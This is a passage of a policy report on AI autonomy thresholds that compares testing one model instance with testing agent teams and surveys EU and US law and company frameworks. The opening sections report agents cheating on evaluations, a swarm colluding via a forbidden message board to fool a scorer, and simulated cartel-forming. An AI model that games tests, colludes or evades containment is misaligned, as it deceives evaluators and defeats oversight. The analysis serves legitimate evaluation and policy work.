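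Earlier tests of single instances gave some warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated frequently in METR's June evaluation. Anderson argues that agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, which suggests that the group strengthened a tendency its members already had. But only a small minority of the agents were running Sol, and a tester can't infer from a high rate of cheating that hundreds of instances will join one another's projects. The models' training may have contributed to this collaboration, since OpenAI now trains some models to work together.

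The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary commercial use. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, according to Anderson. Most customers also don't start tens of thousands of agents at once.

A tester could get some of the missing information with little effort by showing one instance a scripted message board on which other agents propose breaking the rules, and recording how often it joins in. Repeating this with different numbers of scripted supporters would show how far the instance follows a crowd. It wouldn't show what a real group would do next, because scripted agents can't respond with new ideas. Anderson similarly argues that testing one agent might bring out the same bad behaviour but can't show how a swarm would develop.

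### Help that an agent buys or trains

An agent with money or network access can also get help without meeting any copies of itself. FrontierML, a benchmark that EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) attributes to Induction Labs, measures how well agents use money to build better machine-learning systems. For each of its 21 tasks, the agent gets 12 hours and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and on computing power for training. The agent then submits a working model, which has to handle examples the agent has never seen.

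*Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) gives the average gain in score for a human researcher, the best AI system and the best system with openly available weights.

| | Gain with $10 | Gain with $200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 | 13.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | 29.6 | 4.1 |

Opus 5.5 did worse than the human researcher on the same budget, but with $200 it did slightly better than the researcher did with $10. A threshold set at human level would therefore need to state each side's budget. The larger budget also helped Opus about three times as much as it helped Kimi, so a test without money would understate the difference between them.

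In 28% of the runs, agents added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained a new one from scratch. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees this as a step towards AI systems that subcontract work to other systems. That goes somewhat beyond the results, because an agent that buys data and rents chips is buying materials more than hiring help. FrontierML also requires a trained model, so it seems natural to credit that model to the agent, as we would a program it had written.

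It is harder to tell which model did the work when an agent pays another one for help during a task. At the public prices Willison used for the Navier–Stokes estimate, $200 would buy about 4 million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra, twice what the single agent in the booking example used for the whole application. A weak model with $200 to spend could pass the request to Astra and submit the answer. The tester's log would then list only one agent, even though Astra had done most of the work.

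One rule would count another model as a helper if it makes decisions during the run, and as a product if the agent only hands it in at the end. On this rule, FrontierML's submitted models would be products and the rented Astra would be a helper. But an agent might also train a tiny model to remove duplicate pictures from its data. The rule would count that model as a helper, though few people would call it a second agent. The rule would therefore need a minimum size or level of ability, and people could disagree about where to set it.

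A tester who wants a score for one instance can avoid most of this by blocking access to other models and paying only for approved goods, such as data and chips. A tester who wants to know what a deployer could achieve can allow any purchase and include it in the budget. Both testers should report how much money the agent had and what it bought.

### Behaviour, containment and capability

Supporters of single-instance testing can reply that an autonomy threshold is about capability, which most of these findings don't concern. Fixing prices or sabotaging a rival's program is bad behaviour, and finding a forbidden message board is a failure of containment. A regulator can deal with both through rules on conduct and security, and still measure capability by testing one instance.

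This is true of several of the experiments. Flooding the job queue made groups less capable, and groups that ignored their members' private facts did worse than one agent with all the facts. Neither result suggests that a single-instance test would miss a dangerously capable system. Behaviour can also change without much change in capability. Anderson reports that Claude formed illegal cartels in a simulated market and stopped when Anthropic removed certain training from Opus 4.8.

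The reply is weaker when a refusal looks like inability. If a lone agent refuses a task that a team completes, counting only successes makes the lone agent seem unable to do it. Testers can partly correct for this by recording refusals separately or using a version of the model that rarely refuses. They would then be measuring capability again, though Shen and colleagues' results suggest that a lone agent's refusal would offer little protection once a customer ran a team.

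The Hugging Face incident may also involve a real gain in capability. METR believes the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments were likely to ruin the attempt of whichever agent ran them, so only the other agents could use what it learned. More time wouldn't solve this problem for a single agent. But METR adds that without further experiments it's hard to judge how difficult the milestones were, and that coordination may have distracted the agents as well as helped them. During the period METR studied, the agents never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for.

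Containment also affects whether a capability score accurately measures one instance. Suppose an instance can solve 40 of 100 tasks alone and another 20 with solutions that other runs have shared. If the threshold is 50, the tester will conclude that one instance has crossed it, when only the group has. The score can also be too low if an instance gives up its own chance of success to help the rest, as some of the July agents did. A tester who wants to measure one instance therefore has to check that the runs were isolated before using the score, even if the law is concerned only with capability.

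## What current laws and company frameworks attach their thresholds to

Legislators in the EU and the United States have written their rules for advanced AI mostly around trained models and the companies that train them, with much less attention to people who run many copies of those models. None of the laws below sets a threshold score for autonomy. They use other triggers, such as training computation, and leave autonomy testing to developers or to a regulator's judgement.

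### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. An AI system is the working product, which includes further components such as a user interface. The booking team in the earlier example would be one system containing one model, no matter how many instances of the model it ran.

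AI agents have no legal category of their own. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the features that distinguish agents, such as calling tools and planning several steps ahead, increase risks that the existing rules already cover in principle. The European Commission also considers the two existing definitions sufficient. It notes that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents, but the term has no legal effect.

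The heaviest duties for models apply to the class with systemic risk, whose providers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A model enters this class through the Commission decision described earlier, or if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as amended to July 2026, still presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and doesn't mention copies.

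A European Commission decision comes closest to covering teams, because scalability is one of its criteria. "Scalability" could mean that many copies of a model can work together, or that the model can serve many customers, which would have little to do with teams. But under *Recital 111*, the Commission weighs all the criteria together, so it wouldn't need to decide a case on that word alone.

A decision of this kind would still come late for a team of agents that is already running. An official panel of scientists can alert the Commission, or the Commission can act by itself, but the duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. The Commission can also add new benchmarks and indicators to Article 51 without a new Act. A test of delegation could therefore enter EU law fairly easily, though it would still classify the model and not a customer's team.

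The rules for systems depend mainly on purpose. A system for sorting job applicants or running critical infrastructure can be high-risk even if it isn't very capable. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend this approach to connected agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The rules would probably cover 200 agents that screen applicants but not 200 that write ordinary business software, even if the software agents worked with less supervision.

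A recent amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But deployers and system providers may have had transparency duties since August 2026 if their agents talk to people or generate content.

### When changing a model makes someone its provider

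A deployer could take on the duties for models if the law treated it as the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission uses this test:

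Training computation for the modification > ⅓ × training computation for the original model

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations instead (about 3.3 × 10²⁴).

Running copies involves no training, so a deployer that starts 200 instances uses none of this allowance. The Navier–Stokes run took about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, by the rough estimate given earlier. Even if the Commission counted run-time computation, a deployer would need about 25 runs of that size to reach the limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴.

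The test could also miss training that matters. In Jha and colleagues' s³ experiments, a small amount of additional training made small models much better at cooperating. A company that did the same to a large model would probably stay far below the one-third threshold. The European Commission could still argue that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, since one third is only an indication, but its *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances. The argument would be much harder against a deployer that never changed the weights, because there would be no modified model.

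One reason the Commission gives for the rule is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, perhaps including common ways of combining copies. The guidelines don't state this, and they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

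### What the Code of Practice expects developers to test

The most detailed rules on teams of agents are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers of models with systemic risk can sign the Code and follow it to show that they meet their duties, although following it is not conclusive proof. The chapter applies to models, not systems, but under its recitals signatories should consider the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

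The Code requires signatories to consider possible sources of risk, including the ability to work autonomously, access to other AI models, parallelisation, collusion between models and failures of coordination. The list covers both what a team of models can do and how it might misbehave, which many of the experiments described earlier test separately.

The Code requires signatories to consider collusion and miscoordination as tendencies when they identify risks. It gives techniques for safe groups of agents only as an example of a mitigation, so a developer could satisfy the Code without using them. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, slightly overstates these requirements by saying that developers must evaluate the tendencies and use the techniques.

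The rules on elicitation matter more for an autonomy score. Elicitation means the work that testers do to bring out a model's full abilities, for example by improving its prompts, tools or scaffold. Under Appendix 3.2, a signatory must at least match two things:

- the elicitation that people who misuse the model could achieve, in the risk scenario under study
- the way the developer expects people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolding and tools

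For the second, the signatory looks at the systems that it or others plan to build with the model. It also looks at existing systems that use similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. This is close to the third view, but limited to what the signatory can foresee. A developer today could hardly claim that it didn't expect a lead agent with subagents, though it could more easily claim that it didn't expect 200 coordinated copies in a particular arrangement. The Code also has no rule on whether testing ten copies is "equivalent" to testing 200.

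The Code also lets developers set their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Developers must add a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. A signatory could therefore use an autonomy score of 50 as its threshold, but another could choose a different score or test.

Several other provisions could help with teams. Signatories run lighter evaluations between full assessments, and can tie these to changes in run-time computation as well as training. A developer could test again when its largest customers start using ten times as many tokens per project. Under the Code, full evaluations should have enough computing power for long and parallel runs, and at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. METR had 10 business days for its work on Claude Opus 5.5.

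It is unclear how much of this developers do in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the published evaluations of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cited flexible token limits in hacking tests and results that counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Both methods use more computation, but the five attempts are separate and don't involve agents working together.

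### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also attaches its first threshold to the model. It covers developers of "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of the models. A deployer that only runs a model doesn't count as a developer.

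SB 53 comes closer to addressing autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Harm from a model combined with other software can also count if the model materially contributed, so a disaster caused by a team of agents could fall within the definition. But the developer is responsible for assessing that risk in advance, and SB 53 has no equivalent of the Code's rule on matching expected scaffolds. If a developer's framework promises only single-agent tests, the law mostly requires the developer to do only what it promised.

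New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was originally somewhat broader than California's law, but amendments in 2026 brought its main definitions close to California's. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger. The shorter deadline helps only if the developer knows what happened, and a developer may not know much about a team of agents that a customer assembled.

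The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by requiring developers to put advanced AI through a federal evaluation programme, run by the Department of Energy, before releasing it. Developers who didn't comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" by the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, so it would not cover a team of models that each fall below that threshold, however capable the team was.

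If the model is above that line, the bill might apply to some deployers, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who substantially modifies an advanced system. A scaffold that connects 200 copies of the model arguably modifies the system without modifying the model. This is only one possible reading, and a deployer that used the connected copies only internally could argue that it had never released anything.

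### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is broader than the laws in one respect. It covers new frontier models and any agentic system that substantially advances what AI can do, even one that OpenAI only uses internally. Major new features for an existing model can also require a new assessment. OpenAI says its tests should use the best scaffolds available at the time and the product's most capable settings. A multi-agent mode would fit this description, and the separate tests of GPT-5.5 Pro suggest that OpenAI sometimes runs new tests because of a setting.

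OpenAI's framework has no formal threshold for autonomy in general. It lists long-range autonomy as a subject for research, and sets firm thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. One test for the highest level of self-improvement is whether AI lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Like Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration, this test measures progress, so a thousand agents would affect the result only through the progress they produced.

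Anthropic's older policy from 2024 also required a new full assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had built up, even without a large increase in training computation. Such a rule could cover better ways of organising agents, and it doesn't require the company to predict which improvement will matter.

Companies choose and revise these frameworks themselves, and each framework binds only the company that wrote it. A promise by OpenAI to test its own agent teams, for example, would not bind a customer who builds a different team.

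| Text | Trigger | Who has the duty | Copies or orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk class | A model, by training computation or Commission decision | Model provider | Not named, though "scalability" is a criterion |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | A system, by purpose | System provider and deployer | Draft guidelines cover linked agents |
| Code of Practice | A model with systemic risk | Developers that sign | Parallelisation, other models and expected scaffolds |
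| California's SB 53 | A model's training computation and, for most duties, the developer's revenue | Developer | Not named, though harm from combined software can count |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Developer | Not named |
| US Senate bill | Training computation | Developer, including some modifiers | Not named |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | A model's or agentic system's capabilities, and effects on research | OpenAI | Agentic systems and scaffolds |
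| Anthropic's research threshold | Effect on the pace of AI progress | Anthropic | Counted only through effects |

### Two hundred copies of a model below the line

Suppose a developer sets its limit at 50 of 100 autonomy tasks and sells access to a model that completes 40 alone. A software contractor with 15 employees connects 200 copies of the model through its own scaffold, and the copies together complete 60. The contractor never alters the weights and uses the copies to write business software for its clients.

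In the first case, the model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so its developer already owes the EU's duties for systemic risk. If the developer signed the Code, it should have tested the kinds of team it expected customers to build. A developer that knew of similar 200-copy systems and tested only one instance would probably have breached Appendix 3.2. If the contractor's design was new and secret, the developer might have complied with the Code and still published a score of 40. It would have needed a safety margin of more than ten points to catch the model.

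The contractor has none of the duties that apply to models. It may be the provider of an AI system, since it built one and put it into use, but ordinary business software isn't a high-risk purpose. The bans on harmful manipulation and similar practices apply to it, as they do to everyone. If a client used the same team of agents to screen job applicants, the contractor would probably take on high-risk duties, though not before December 2027. Those duties would depend on the purpose, so they would also apply if a single weak agent did the screening.

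If the model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, the presumption of systemic risk would not apply, and the developer might have no duty to run an autonomy test. The Commission could still cite the team's results as evidence of the model's autonomy and scalability and move the model into the stricter class. That would give duties to the developer, which might never have heard of the contractor, rather than to the contractor, which knows how the system works.

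In California and New York, neither company has duties under the frontier laws if the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Above that figure, a developer with enough revenue must publish and follow its framework, but the contractor still has no duties because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The contractor's revenue is also far too low for the main duties to apply. The Senate bill might cover the contractor, but only if "substantially modifies" is read broadly and the contractor released the system to others.

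| Duty | Model above 10²⁶ operations | Model below 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model alone | Developer, in the EU | No one, unless the Commission acts |
| Test teams it can reasonably foresee | Developer, if it signed the Code | No one, unless the Commission acts |
| Test this particular team before use | No one | No one |
| Tell a regulator that the team scored 60 | No one | No one |

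The last two rows show the main gap. Only the contractor has complete information about the team, but it doesn't have to test the team, stop at 50 or tell anyone the result. The developer could learn of the team from its usage records and may have a contract that lets it cut off access, but neither the records nor the contract gives a regulator a score. If the contractor had downloaded the weights, the developer wouldn't have the usage records.

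Ordinary law still applies. A court could hold the contractor liable for damage its agents caused, and hacking remains a crime whether a person or an AI agent does it. But an autonomy threshold is supposed to work before harm occurs, and these rules mostly take effect afterward.

Reporting has a similar weakness. A developer covered by the EU rules must report serious incidents involving its model. The Code notes that information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost before the developer hears of it, and calls for signatories to monitor how people use their models. Reconstructing the July attack on Hugging Face was slow even on OpenAI's own systems, and a developer would find it much harder to reconstruct an incident involving a customer's private scaffold.

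### Four ways to draft the threshold

A legislator who wanted to close this gap could write the threshold in at least four ways. The costs below use the public GPT-6 Astra price of about $50 per million output tokens. They treat all tokens as output, so they are probably too high, but the comparison between them still holds. The single agent that builds the booking application costs $100 a run, and the six-instance team costs $200. If each of the contractor's 200 copies uses as many tokens as the single agent, one project costs $20,000.

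| Draft | Can the developer foresee the result? | Cost of 1,000 test runs | Easiest way round it | Burden on small deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | Yes | $100,000 | Run more copies | None |
| Largest team the developer offers | Yes | Depends on the team | Let customers build the team | None |
| Any system a deployer assembles | No, if the developer has the duty | $20 million for the 200-copy team | Hide or rename the system | Heavy, if deployers have the duty |
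| Model test plus a test for large deployers | Yes, for its own part | $100,000, plus the deployer's test | Split a large project | Light below the stated scale |

The one-instance draft is the easiest for a developer to follow, and small deployers can ignore it. But the contractor can cross the threshold without breaking any rule, so this is hardly evasion. Lowering the limit from 50 to 40 would cover this model but would have the same drawback as the safety margins discussed earlier.

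A rule based on the largest team the developer offers would cover a product like OpenAI's ultra mode, and the developer would know exactly what to test. But the developer decides how large that team is. It could offer teams of four and sell customers the tools to connect 200. It could also release open weights and offer no team at all, in which case the rule would require testing only one instance. Legislators might instead use the number of requests that one customer may run at once, but large customers need high limits for work that doesn't involve a team, such as answering 5,000 people at the same time.

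With the third draft, much depends on who has to do the testing. A developer who has to test can't foresee every system that others might build, although a list of reference systems and a fixed budget would narrow the task. The European Commission's Code already does something similar for security. It describes one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A threshold could describe a deployer the same way, by staff, time and money, and the developer would test what such a deployer could build. This would make it easier to foresee which systems to test, but the contractor might still build a better one than the developer tested.

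If deployers do the testing, the rule applies to the system that actually runs, but it would also apply to a shop that has two agents answer its email. At $200 a run, testing the booking team 1,000 times would cost $200,000. Most small firms would ignore such a rule or stop using teams of agents.

The fourth draft avoids this by excluding small systems. The developer tests the model, including any parallel modes it sells, and a deployer tests its own system only above a stated scale. That scale shouldn't be a number of copies, since a deployer can rearrange the same work to use fewer. A $10,000 threshold for one connected project would exempt the booking team by a wide margin but cover the contractor's team, even though the contractor has only 15 employees. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt the contractor. "Connected" could be defined using Aguirre's method of adding up the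 computation behind a given output.

The deployer's test is the hard part because a thousand runs would cost the contractor $20 million, so it would have to run far fewer. If its team completed 6 of 10 tasks, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from about 26% to 88%, so the true rate could be on either side of the 50% line. With 30 successes in 50 tasks, the interval would still be about 45% to 74%, and the test would cost $1 million. To keep testing affordable, the rule could let deployers use records from real projects, including how often a person had to step in. Those projects would be easier or harder than the standard tasks, so the records would be better for spotting a system far above the line than for judging a close case. Deployers with nearly identical systems could also share one test.

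A deployer could try to stay under the limit by splitting a project among several accounts, switching to cheaper models, or having an employee pass results between two smaller teams. Splitting a project among accounts is a problem for customer identification. Switching to cheaper models may be harmless if they can do less, but Wang and colleagues found that teams of cheaper models sometimes beat a stronger model at equal cost, so a limit in dollars would need regular revision. Having an employee pass results puts a person back into the work, but a person who only copies files adds little oversight.

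The developer's test would also have to inform the deployer's. EU law already makes most developers of general-purpose models give technical information to companies that build on them. If that information included the model's scores as a single instance and in a few standard teams, it would help a deployer judge how close its own system might be to the threshold. The deployer could then skip its own test if the model scored 5 and run a careful one if the model scored 45.

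Of the four drafts, only this one would place a duty on the contractor without also placing it on nearly every firm that uses agents. It works best where a developer or cloud company can see the spending. A deployer that runs downloaded weights on its own machines has no bill for a regulator to check, so scale would have to be measured by computation or hardware instead, and enforcement would depend largely on the deployer's own reports.
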